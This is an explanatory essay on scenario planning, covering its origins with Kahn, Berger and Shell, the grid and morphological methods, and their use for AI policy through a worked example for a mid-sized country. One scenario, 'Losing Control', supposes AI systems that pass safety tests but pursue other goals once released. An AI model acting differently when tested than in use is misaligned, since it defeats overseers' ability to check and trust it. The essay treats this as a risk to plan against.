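# Scenario planning with several divergent futures, and its use for advanced AI

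## What scenario planning is and where it came from

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future. Planners describe several contrasting futures, work out what could lead to each, and ask how their plans would fare in each one. The method grew out of American defence analysis and French public planning of the 1950s. Large companies took it up around 1970, and governments and researchers now use it to think about artificial intelligence (AI).

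The main alternative to scenario planning is the forecast, a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score. An example is "There is a 50% chance of AGI by 2032", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Once 2032 has passed, people can check whether AGI arrived, and anyone who has made many such forecasts can check whether the events they put at 50% happened about half the time. But this forecast doesn't include a cause. AGI might arrive because companies kept building larger systems or because AI systems took over most of the research, and a government would probably want to act differently in the two cases.

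A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, with the causes that lead there. A scenario set is the several scenarios that one exercise offers together, and its makers choose them to differ from one another. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offer four:

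- **Progress Stalls.** AI in 2030 looks much like AI in 2025, because larger models stop bringing gains or investors pull out. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- **Progress Slows.** Gains continue but shrink, as researchers use up the easy improvements.
- **Progress Continues.** Bigger training runs or new algorithms keep up the recent pace, much as computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades.
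- **Progress Accelerates.** AI systems contribute more and more to AI research itself, and by 2030 they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks.

Some of the contrast between the scenarios comes from extending the same measurements under different assumptions about what causes the trend. Hobbs and colleagues measure software tasks by the time a human expert would need, and track the length of task that an AI system completes more than half the time. Their evidence ends in October 2025, when the figure was about two hours. For Progress Stalls they allow one more doubling, to four hours. For Progress Continues they extend the existing trend, a doubling roughly every seven months, and reach 24 days by mid-2030. (As a rough check, about 56 months remain, enough for eight doublings, which turn two hours into 512 hours, or 21 days of 24 hours each.) For Progress Accelerates they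 make each doubling 10% quicker than the one before, which takes the figure past a month.

Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the four scenarios or claim that they cover every possibility. For example, AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off, which would mix two of them. People use a set of scenarios for a different kind of question from the one they ask a forecaster. A labour ministry that plans to retrain office workers over five years might ask a forecaster how likely AI is to do those workers' new jobs by 2030. With the four scenarios, it can stress-test the plan by asking how it would fare in each. If the plan looks sensible when progress stalls or slows but pointless when it accelerates, the ministry may prefer shorter courses that it can change along the way.

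### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How much planners need scenarios depends on what they know about the possible outcomes and the odds of each. Under risk, they know both. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and rebuilding costs £200,000, the expected annual loss per house is £200, and an insurer can set a premium from that. Under uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but have no reliable odds for them, as when a country holds its first free election. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the odds, or even on the possible outcomes.

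The insurer's calculation doesn't work under deep uncertainty because people don't agree on what numbers to put into it. Suppose a government wants to know how much to spend on preventing an AI disaster that would cost £100 billion. An adviser who puts the chance at 1% calculates an expected loss of £1 billion, while one who puts it at 50% calculates £50 billion. The government can average the two, but it has no record of past AI disasters to help it judge which adviser to trust more.

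AI seems to fit the description fairly well. Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted found it plausible that AI would broadly surpass people by 2030, while others doubted that it would match them even over decades. The experts also pointed to "unknown unknowns", developments nobody has yet thought to list. But when Hobbs and colleagues asked what level of performance they expected in 2030, their answers fell within Progress Slows and Progress Continues. A forecaster could fairly say that the experts did hold rough probabilities, which someone should have written down.

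### Three kinds of scenario

Practitioners use "scenario" for several things. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts them by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. *Scenario methods*, from the arts and research network FoAM, names the two sub-types of each kind. The AI questions in the table are illustrations.

| Kind | Question | Sub-types | Example for AI |
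|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecast (events take their expected course); what-if (one named event occurs) | How many programmers will firms employ in 2030 if hiring trends hold? What if the price of computing doubles? |
| Exploratory | What can happen? | External (forces the user doesn't control); strategic (the user's own choices) | What could fast AI progress do to a country that builds no AI? What could follow if it founded a national laboratory? |
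| Normative | How can we reach a target? | Preserving (adjust the present system); transforming (replace the parts that block the way) | How could every hospital have safe diagnostic AI by 2035, with today's regulators or with new ones? |

The predictive row is contentious. Börjeson and colleagues concede that the founders of the method would have refused to call such work a scenario, but they include it because many practitioners do. The narrower usage is clearer wherever forecasters and scenario planners disagree, since the wider one makes every forecast a scenario. The scheme is not settled either. Börjeson and colleagues review nine earlier typologies and find no consensus, and they note that a single study can contain more than one type. The OECD set, for example, has an exploratory purpose, but the task lengths in it are what-if calculations.

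Unlike other scenarios, a normative scenario starts from a wanted future and describes how to reach it. The usual technique is backcasting, which means working backwards from that future to the steps that would lead there. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* extends the idea to futures one wants to avoid, and defends using rather implausible goals, such as a world government or total arms control. The analyst compares the goal with the present and its likely continuation, and may have to adjust both descriptions to connect them.

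### Kahn, Berger and the spread of the method

The American line begins with Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that grew out of a US Air Force project. Kahn thought that military planning rested on wishful thinking, and he wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start by accident and what could follow. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, credits him with convincing the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many outcomes, some much better than others. Kahn insisted that his scenarios were hypothetical, so he saw no need to give them probabilities.

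In 1961 Kahn left to found the Hudson Institute, where he turned to social and economic questions. His book with Anthony Wiener, *The Year 2000* (1967), brought the word "scenario" into the planning literature. Its chapter on method, available as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, describes scenarios as attempts to set out in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Kahn and Wiener list seven uses. They argue that writing scenarios breaks the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present. It also makes analysts work through details they could avoid in an abstract discussion, and it supplies invented case histories where real ones are scarce, as with nuclear war between two nuclear powers, which has never happened. They caution that scenarios may help little or not at all with possibilities they leave out.

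Kahn and Wiener also answer two objections. The first is that only a paranoid mind could invent such crises. They reply that a planner's job is to attend to the many ways in which things can go wrong. The second is that scenarios may be so far from reality that they mislead. They reply that nobody is using scenarios to predict, so a critic should attack the particular scenario rather than the method. They also warn against keeping to the most plausible cases, because history often turns out in ways that observers would have found implausible. This defence is reasonable, but if a scenario that misses what happens doesn't count against the method, its users need some other evidence that it works. Kahn and Wiener argue that the method is useful but don't test it.

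In the same decade, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre in France for what he called *la prospective*, after conventional forecasting had repeatedly failed there. Berger held that people make the future, and he wanted to give politicians positive images of it to guide their decisions. His scenarios were therefore mostly normative, while Kahn's explored what could go wrong. Pierre Massé brought the approach into France's national economic plans in the 1960s. Bertrand de Jouvenel, who coined the word *futuribles* for possible futures, used it to imagine better societies and the steps towards them. From the mid-1970s, Michel Godet made the French school more mathematical, with computer programs that identify the key variables and estimate the probabilities of scenarios, which Kahn had refused to do on principle.

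Companies turned to scenarios because their forecasts had failed. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes corporate planners at the end of the 1960s who believed that their firms had spent millions on futures that would never come. Energy companies, for instance, had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because forecasts predicted growth, and ended up with chronic overcapacity. The forecasts drew on recent economic data and left out political and social change, which planners assumed nobody could calculate. In December 1969 the Hudson Institute began a study of the future corporation and its surroundings. General Electric wrote four scenarios of the world and the American economy in 1971. Around the same time, the oil company Shell, whose planner Pierre Wack knew Kahn's work, began the scenarios that made the method famous.

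In 1983 Diffenbach reported that 68% of the large organisations he surveyed used alternative scenarios. In 1987 Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell, founded the consultancy Global Business Network in California with four partners. By 1998 it had nearly 100 clients, including IBM and the government of Singapore, each paying $35,000 a year for membership. The consultancy and Shell made one technique the default, a grid of four futures built on two uncertainties. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) count 23 techniques in eight categories and regret that many practitioners know only the grid.

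The popularity of scenario planning is weak evidence that it works, perhaps weaker than popularity usually is. Fosbrook argues that scenarios became established in business through the "thought leadership" industry, with companies relying on the charisma of well-known practitioners. Governments also adopted the method, usually as one part of a larger foresight system. *Six foresight frames* covers such systems in Finland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Wallonia and Russia, and treats scenario work as one of six approaches, alongside prediction, planning and building visions.

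### AGI, superintelligence and the turn to AI

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nearly every scenario set about advanced AI includes superintelligence and AGI, but writers define their boundaries differently. Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 means human level, and their version of AGI needs a 5 on all nine. In the scenario Progress Accelerates, AI gets a 5 on seven abilities and a 4 on the two physical ones, handling objects and robotics. This falls short of their standard, but anyone who defines AGI by cognitive work alone would say it had arrived. A forecast of "AGI by 2032" can't be scored until somebody settles which definition applies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, find the term "AGI" too vague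 to be much help and prefer "transformative AI", because AI could change society irreversibly without thinking like a person.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted clearer terms partly so that researchers could explore a wider range of AI futures. Over the next few years, the method spread through the field. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, urged readers of the International Monetary Fund's magazine to prepare for AI that may surpass human intelligence. Regulators had a more immediate need to identify possible harms, because the European Union's draft AI Act referred to "reasonably foreseeable risks". Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) cite that phrase in *Anticipating Impacts*, for which they collected stories of about 300 words from 119 news readers, technology developers and content creators on the harm that generative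 AI might do to news within five years. The UK Government has published two sets of five scenarios for 2030, in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* and the later *AI Scenarios 2030*. In December 2025 the IMF held its own scenario exercise with the University of Virginia. The resulting note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, calls for treating AI as a transition that matters to whole economies rather than as an ordinary technology shock. The OECD paper followed in February 2026.

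People who agree that AI's future is deeply uncertain disagree about how to describe it. Planners in the Shell tradition write a few contrasting stories by group judgement and usually leave out probabilities. Practitioners of morphological analysis list every combination of outcomes for several uncertainties and remove the inconsistent ones. Modellers test a plan against hundreds or thousands of computed futures to find the conditions under which it fails. Forecasters want a probability on each claim so that they can later check who was right. *AI 2027* describes one path in close detail, on the theory that a concrete story teaches more than several vague ones. Designers of crisis games assign roles, set up a situation, and let the players' moves decide what happens next.

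## A few contrasting stories without probabilities

In the Shell tradition, which practitioners call "intuitive logics", planners write a few contrasting stories, usually without probabilities. Peter Schwartz taught the method to leaders of very large companies, and people who work on AI policy now use versions of it. Its proponents have an argument for leaving out the probabilities.

### The case against giving probabilities

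Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, the first of his two articles in the Harvard Business Review, argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, and in most years it is. Managers come to rely on the forecasts, which then fail in the years when something large changes. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that American output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. Wack didn't expect better forecasters to solve this problem, because he thought business had become too unstable for anyone to make a single right projection from the past.

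Wack also thought that managers ignore good warnings because each of them makes decisions within a mental model of the world, which he called a "microcosm". An oil executive who has seen demand grow for twenty years will think about where to put the next refinery, and may never ask whether to build one. A report on falling demand won't change much, because it doesn't fit the executive's model. Wack concluded that planners should aim to change the model, and that a well-written document was worth little if it didn't. Kees van der Heijden, who also worked on scenarios at Shell, described scenario planning as a strategic conversation.

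On this view, a probability lets managers avoid planning for an unwelcome future. Suppose planners tell a board that the company has a 15% chance of losing most of its oil supply within three years. Directors who dislike the message can accept the number and plan only for the other 85%. If the planners instead present two stories with causes that the directors can't easily fault, the directors have to say what they would do in each. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, describe the rule taught at Oxford as "plausible, not probable". They hold that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty.

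These are separate arguments, and the one about managers is easier to challenge. A board that multiplied a 15% probability by the cost of losing its oil supply wouldn't ignore the risk, so a forecaster could argue that the directors need training rather than stories. Experiments are needed to find out whether stories change what people decide.

The school also claims that scenarios help people find opportunities. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes Wack as saying that scenarios have a protective purpose, understanding risk, and an entrepreneurial one, discovering options that managers didn't know they had. He thought the entrepreneurial purpose mattered more in the long run.

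### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

In 1965 Shell introduced a six-year planning system built on the assumption that the oil business would keep expanding. A separate study of the year 2000 suggested that it couldn't. Shell then asked a dozen of its companies and divisions to look 15 years ahead, and Wack, who worked for Shell's French company, tried Herman Kahn's scenarios.

Pierre Wack's first attempt, in 1970, was a grid of four scenarios based on whether France would have a lot of natural gas or a little and whether the French government would open up its oil market. He found them almost useless for making decisions, because they led to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. Shell's head office had the same trouble in 1971 with four scenarios that covered continued growth, a tripling of the taxes that oil-producing countries charged, a weak world economy, and a shift to coal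 and nuclear power. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers couldn't see what to do with them.

Wack decided that the planners had listed uncertainties without working out which outcomes were already certain, which he called "predetermined elements". After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, people can know that a flood will reach Benares within days, because the rain has already fallen. Shell's planners looked for the equivalent in oil by studying each producing country's interests. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so its government would want higher prices rather than higher output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground than to sell it and let inflation erode the money. Wack's team found no exporter with both ample reserves and a use for all the revenue. The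 importing countries needed more oil each year, and the planners expected demand to grow faster in the mid-1970s.

In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the companies. In one version private companies solved the problem, in another governments stepped in, and in the third nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners included this family mainly to show managers what their existing plans required. B1 needed ten years of low economic growth. B2 had everyone muddling through, and Wack admits that his team couldn't justify it rationally. B3 needed three miracles: huge oil discoveries everywhere at once, producing countries happy to run down their reserves, and no war or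 accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for any one province. Even with only three provinces, the chance of success in all of them would have been 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%, if the chances were independent.

Top managers were impressed enough to extend scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and to warn the governments of the main importing countries. But within months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

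In 1973, the planners therefore put the disruption into every main scenario and compared Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. For managers who still wanted to expand, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. The planners used these to measure regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. If Shell stopped building refineries in 1973 and the shock came in 1978, the regret would be roughly the profit that those refineries would have earned in between. The planners also tailored their message to each part of the company, telling the exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions and the refiners that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry.

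In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Arab producers cut supplies, and the price of oil soared. Wack writes that these events soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions, and he thinks this helped the company adjust faster. The Harvard Business Review's introduction to his article also credits scenario planning with a success in 1981. Other companies were stockpiling oil after the start of the Iran-Iraq war, but Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed.

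The story supports intuitive logics less clearly than its reputation suggests, because Wack kept using likelihoods. He describes the A family as the most likely outcome, and he used the 30% estimate to discredit B3. By 1973 he considered the disruption certain and left open only its timing, its size and governments' responses, which is close to a bold forecast. His team's strength was working out what each producer would want, which a good forecaster would also have had to do.

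### What historians dispute

*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives at Oxford, describes Wack's and Schwartz's accounts as "mythologization" and makes three points against them. First, other people also saw trouble coming, and President Nixon had to acknowledge an approaching fuel shortage in 1972. Second, Shell also used the scenarios for influence, showing the first ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Third, economic historians on Shell's payroll wrote the company history that helped make the scenarios a global brand.

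The influence argument and Wack's account fit the same facts. Wack says openly that his team briefed governments and presents the briefings as a public warning, while *Ghost in a Shell* treats them as a company defending its position. Shell is famous for its foresight, but its archives barely mention the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels. *Ghost in a Shell* concludes that the planners didn't use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s.

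Historians also disagree about how much of the price rise came from the war and how much from a tight market and the producers' wish to conserve their oil. Shell's A scenarios didn't depend on a war, so its planners deserve more credit if the market and the producers mattered more.

The method is famous largely because Shell anticipated the 1973 oil shock, though its defenders often say that prediction was never the aim. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article and Roger and Doganova's *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* both say this about Shell. If prediction wasn't the aim, the method should be judged by what managers did differently, and there is little evidence about that. Wack was describing his own work more than ten years later, and nobody can know what Shell would have done without scenarios. His figure of one third suggests that most of the company hadn't changed course before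 the shock.

The later record is mixed as well. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports that Shell produced new global scenarios every three years, so its leaders evidently found them worth paying for. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, think the later sets were perhaps less brilliant but had far more effect, because senior leaders took responsibility for them and Shell redesigned its planning system around them. The management magazine *strategy+business*, however, finds that most companies that write scenarios struggle to turn them into decisions.

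### Building a grid step by step

The standard method today is a tidier version of the grid that disappointed Wack in 1970. Suppose a mid-sized country with no leading AI company wants to use it.

Planners begin with a focal question, which names a decision and the person who has to make it. For AI, it might be "Which of three AI policies should the government put in its 2027 budget?" A question like "What is the future of AI?" would give them no way to decide what to leave out. Asking about a decision also brings out assumptions. For example, the finance ministry may be assuming that AI will raise tax revenue without eliminating many jobs, which is risky if nobody has examined that assumption.

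Next they list the driving forces, which are the factors that could change the answer, and separate the predetermined ones from the uncertain ones. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. If most of that money has gone into data centres, a lot of computing power will exist in every scenario, and the government can plan on being able to rent some.

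The group then ranks the forces by importance and uncertainty. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Driving force | Importance | Uncertainty | What the planners do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres already paid for | 4 | 1 | Put it in every scenario |
| When AI automates most AI research | 5 | 5 | Use it as an axis |
| Whether alignment proves tractable | 5 | 5 | Use it as an axis |
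| How quickly firms replace workers | 4 | 4 | Let it vary within the stories |
| The price of office software | 1 | 3 | Leave it out |

Alignment means making AI pursue the goals people intend. It is tractable if researchers can find methods that keep working as systems become more capable. Ranking the forces stops the group from spending time on uncertain but unimportant ones. It also exposes disagreements, since a minister who scores alignment at 1 has to explain why to a colleague who scores it at 5.

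The top two critical uncertainties become the axes. One axis is whether AI automates most AI research before 2029 or still hasn't by 2035, and the other is whether alignment proves tractable. Planners choose extremes because contrast is more informative. This leaves out the years from 2029 to 2035, so they should check later whether a date like 2032 would change any conclusion. They should also check that the outcome on one axis doesn't determine the outcome on the other. Fast automation might make alignment harder by leaving less time for it, but all four combinations still seem possible.

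The planners now write a story for each combination, explain what causes the events in it, and give it a name. Wack came to think that his six scenarios of 1972 were far too many and needed names that conveyed what drove each one. In his second article, Wack recalls telling a well-known futurist that his set of six was beautifully written but "impenetrable".

- **Rapid Boom** (before 2029, tractable). By 2028 AI systems design and run most experiments at the leading companies, and each generation helps to build the next. Alignment methods keep working, so firms trust AI with whole jobs. Medicine and other services get cheaper, but unemployment rises quickly and most of the profit goes to a few foreign companies.
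- **Losing Control** (before 2029, not tractable). Research speeds up in the same way, but systems that behave well in safety tests pursue other goals once they are in use. Companies keep releasing them because their rivals do. Governments have months to react.
- **Better Tools** (not by 2035, tractable). AI still can't choose which research questions are worth pursuing, so progress depends on people. The systems do what their users want, and firms adopt them gradually.
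- **Faulty Tools** (not by 2035, not tractable). Progress is slow and developers can't get rid of serious failures. Hospitals and banks limit their use of AI after accidents, none of which is large enough to cause alarm.

### Three policies in four futures

The stress test rates how each policy would fare in each story, and the ratings are illustrative judgements. The first policy is a reporting duty, which requires developers to tell a regulator before they start a large training run and to share their safety-test results afterwards. Under the second, the government automatically pays extra income support when unemployment rises well above its recent average. The third is a public fund that builds open models, which anyone can download and modify.

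| Policy | Rapid Boom | Losing Control | Better Tools | Faulty Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Acceptable: shows who is pulling ahead | Good: may give the only early warning | Acceptable: little use, small cost | Good: builds a record of failures |
| Income support | Good: reaches people as they lose jobs | Acceptable: helps workers, leaves the main danger | Acceptable: costs little unless triggered | Acceptable: costs little unless triggered |
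| Open-model fund | Mixed: spreads the gains, also to criminals | Harmful: nobody can recall the copies | Good: the country can adapt AI to its needs | Mixed: helps researchers, spreads faulty systems |

The reporting duty and the income support work acceptably in every story, which makes them robust plans. A robust plan does acceptably well in many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. The income support is robust mainly because its trigger keeps the cost low in futures where people don't need it. The fund is the best of the three policies in Better Tools and the worst in Losing Control.

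Going through the cells also improves the policies. In Rapid Boom, income support is hard to pay for. If the country has 10 million workers and unemployment goes from 5% to 15%, paying £12,000 a year to each of the extra million unemployed people costs £12 billion a year, and the government also loses the income tax they paid. It might look for a way to tax AI profits earned in the country, or buy shares in AI companies while they're cheaper. In Losing Control, the reporting duty is weak if the regulator can only read the reports, so a minister might add a power to halt a training run.

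In Better Tools, the opportunity is larger than the risk. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI does much worse at reasoning tasks in languages with little training data, and a public fund could build models for a language that large companies neglect. In Faulty Tools, safety researchers have a decade to catch up, but the scenario shows a flaw in the reporting duty. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If the government sets a threshold in 2027 and that trend continues, the computing power needed will halve six times by 2031, so a developer could match a system at the original threshold with one sixty-fourth of the computing power. The regulator would not hear about the new system unless the government kept lowering the threshold.

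Finally, the planners choose signposts, which are observable events or measures that indicate which scenario is coming about. For research automation, they might track how much work at leading AI companies is done without human direction. For alignment, they could compare how systems behave in safety tests with how they behave after release. A signpost becomes a trigger when the government ties it to a decision in advance. For example, the government could decide now that the fund will stop releasing models if two generations in a row pass their tests and then cause serious harm in use. This would keep most of the fund's benefits in Better Tools and reduce the damage in Losing Control, provided the evidence arrived before the fund released something dangerous.

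### AI scenario sets

Published AI scenario sets are often simpler than this grid. Anton Korinek's 2023 article for the International Monetary Fund varied only whether and when AGI arrives. In his three scenarios, AI develops as an ordinary technology, AGI arrives in about 20 years, or AGI arrives in about five years, around 2028. A finance ministry could use these scenarios to test a pension plan, but not to judge whether AGI would be safe.

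Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, argues that people who work on AI risk need scenarios because nobody can forecast the subject reliably. It points out that AI experts give very different answers in surveys, and that their answers change with the wording of the question. In one forecasting tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging. Forecasters also lack base rates, their usual starting point, because humanity has never been through a comparable transition. These are good reasons to distrust any single number, but they don't show that scenarios do better, and Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios and forecasts together. A strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, as the open-model fund does, and forecasters can then try to estimate which group of scenarios is more likely.

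Convergence Analysis considers two uncertainties together by combining Korinek's three timelines with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, taken from the AI company Anthropic. This gives nine scenarios. The scores in the table are invented to show why it matters to judge the two uncertainties together, and higher scores are better for humanity.

| Making AI safe is | AI stays ordinary | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
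|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Moderately hard | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Very hard | 1 | −3 | −12 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | −1 |

AGI in 20 years scores higher on average than AGI in five, but if making AI safe is easy, the five-year future is better because people get the benefits sooner. A policy that delays AGI from five years to 20 loses 3 points in the top row and gains 9 in the row where safety is very hard, so nobody can rate it by considering timelines alone. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a study by Hua and Belfield, who asked how well European competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their uncertainties had 486 possible combinations, so they mostly examined the uncertainties one at a time and could have missed combined effects like this one. The averages in the table also assume that each row has a one-in-three chance, because they weight the rows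 equally.

The OECD's four trajectories to 2030 vary the speed of AI progress, and none depends on whether people can control the result. Hobbs and colleagues cover some of the other uncertainties in eight variants. In one, robots improve faster than expected, and in another, AI becomes very capable but still has a poor memory.

The paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios, but it isn't neutral between them. In the case against Progress Stalls, it says that some algorithmic advances are "likely" by 2030 and that bigger models are "likely" to bring at least some improvement. The experts consulted for the paper expected something like the middle two scenarios. A reader could reasonably conclude that these are more probable than the extremes, but couldn't tell by how much. For a forecaster, this may be worse than either giving probabilities or staying neutral, because the paper implies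 a judgement that nobody can score.

Some of this work still draws on Shell. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an explosion in its abilities, for policymakers to test their policies against. The Centre lists Shell's 2025 energy scenarios among the examples it drew on. It chose its own scenarios partly for being diverse and thought-provoking, qualities that Wack also valued.

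### Why these two axes?

Critics of the grid object that the choice of two axes is arbitrary and hides everything else. In the worked example, the reporting duty did acceptably well in all four cells, but the grid left out where companies train their models. If every large training run takes place abroad, a mid-sized country's reporting duty covers none of them. The policy looked robust because all four stories shared the unstated assumption that some large runs would take place in the country.

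Planners who study the same subject also choose different axes. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds its grid from AI advancement and the development of workers' talent. The British insurer Unum, which sells employee benefits, also studied AI and jobs, but its axes were whether AI would displace workers or create skilled jobs, and how far the government would intervene.

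The school replies that the axes should depend on who the scenarios are for. Ramirez and colleagues advise planners to start from the "ghost scenario", the future that an organisation's present strategy already takes for granted. Unum's strategy team identified it from a survey of executives and interviews with them. The executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption from AI. Workshop participants then took pairs of cards with opposite claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs and that it causes widespread job losses, and mapped events that could lead to each outcome by 2040. Unum sells insurance that works alongside state healthcare and benefits, so government intervention was an obvious second axis, though it might not be for a software company. Unum kept the ghost scenario in the final set, with three alternatives. Wack had also thought it essential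 to include a future that managers would recognise, since they might otherwise reject the whole set.

On this account, the axes test the two assumptions that would hurt a particular user most if they were wrong. That is a good answer to the charge that the choice of axes is arbitrary, and Convergence Analysis agrees that no single set of uncertainties is correct for every purpose. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the grid hides things. Interviews bring out assumptions that managers hold. At the Finnish food company Fazer, the planners' other example, interviews produced a list of 15 assumptions that all the senior managers recognised. Interviews are less likely to reveal a factor that nobody in the company has thought about. The evidence that the approach works also comes from people with a stake in it, since the article's four authors include a manager from each of the two companies.

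Wack's own remedy was more analysis. He treated simple grids as a first draft that helps planners understand the system, and expected them to study the causes and then build a better set of scenarios. A summary by Futurescreening (2015) of later research on his papers warns executives against consultants who sell a two-day workshop as a substitute for deep thinking. Under his approach, the country with the reporting duty would go back to the list of driving forces, notice that the location of training runs matters, and draw a second grid with that as an axis. It could repeat this for each new uncertainty, but five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 32 combinations, too many to write as stories. Practitioners of morphological analysis start from the full list of combinations instead.

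## Building scenarios from combinations of uncertainties

Suppose the country with the reporting duty starts again with five uncertainties. Its planners keep the timing of automated AI research and the difficulty of alignment, and add whether large training runs take place in the country, whether open models keep up with the best closed ones, and whether firms replace many office workers by 2030. Each uncertainty has two outcomes, which makes 32 combinations, and a set of four stories can contain only four of them. For each story, the planners also have to choose outcomes for the three uncertainties that aren't axes, which planners usually do by instinct.

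People who choose combinations by instinct tend to repeat the same ones. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) argue that workshops suffer from tunnel vision, which leads people to favour familiar futures, and from anchoring, which keeps each story close to whatever the group assumed first. Scenario planning is supposed to correct these biases, but *Polyscene* describes the evidence that it does as mixed.

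Practitioners of morphological analysis try to avoid this by writing stories only at the end, from the combinations that survive a consistency check.

### Zwicky's box

The method comes from the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky. Ritchey (1998) sets out his five steps in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*. The analyst states the problem precisely, lists every parameter that might matter, and builds a "morphological box" with one cell for each combination of values. They then examine all the cells and put the most suitable ones into practice.

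One of Ritchey's examples adapts Zwicky's work on engines. Energy starts in one of five forms, passes through one of five, and is stored in one of five, which makes 125 combinations. The combination of kinetic to electrical to chemical describes a hydroelectric plant that charges a battery, and chemical to thermal to kinetic describes a combustion engine that spins a flywheel. An engineer who works through all 125 has to consider conversions that might otherwise never have come to mind.

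Larger problems have too many cells to read. After the Cold War, the Swedish defence research agency where Ritchey worked used the method to rethink the country's bomb shelters. The full version had ten parameters and more than 100,000 combinations, and a shortened one with six parameters still had 2,304. Two later analysts, Russell Rhyne and Ute von Reibnitz, had independently found a way to reduce such numbers by checking pairs of values instead of whole combinations. For example, if an enemy would concentrate its bombs on the large cities, exposing all citizens to the same risk is inconsistent with giving no region priority. Striking out that pair removes every combination that contains it. The shortened version had only 201 pairs to check, and checking them left 45 possible policies.

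The saving depends on the number of uncertainties. With k uncertainties that have two outcomes each, there are 2^k combinations. The uncertainties form k(k−1)/2 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so planners make 2k(k−1) judgements.

| Two-valued uncertainties | Combinations | Pairs of outcomes to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 40 |
| 9 | 512 | 144 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 420 |

With five uncertainties, reading all the combinations is quicker than checking pairs of outcomes, but fifteen produce too many combinations to read. Checking pairs can miss impossible combinations, because three outcomes can be compatible two at a time and still be impossible together, as when a government can afford any two of three programmes but not all three. Nine uncertainties with two outcomes each contain 672 triples of outcomes but only 512 full combinations, so a planner who wanted to check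 every triple would do better to read the combinations.

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, distinguishes three reasons for striking out a pair of outcomes. They may contradict each other by definition, be very implausible in practice, or break a norm that the planners have adopted. He warns planners to use the last reason with care and label it clearly. He also reports that the check typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

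In a study of AI, planners will probably base most removals on plausibility, because few outcomes contradict each other by definition. In the country's example, the planners might decide that firms can't replace many office workers by 2030 if AI hasn't automated AI research by 2035. That pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so one judgement removes a quarter of the futures. A critic could reply that AI may become good at office work long before it can do research. If the critic is right, the planners have wrongly removed all eight. Kahn and Wiener's warning that history often looks implausible in advance therefore applies with some force to a matrix, where one mistaken judgement can remove many more futures than rejecting a single story would.

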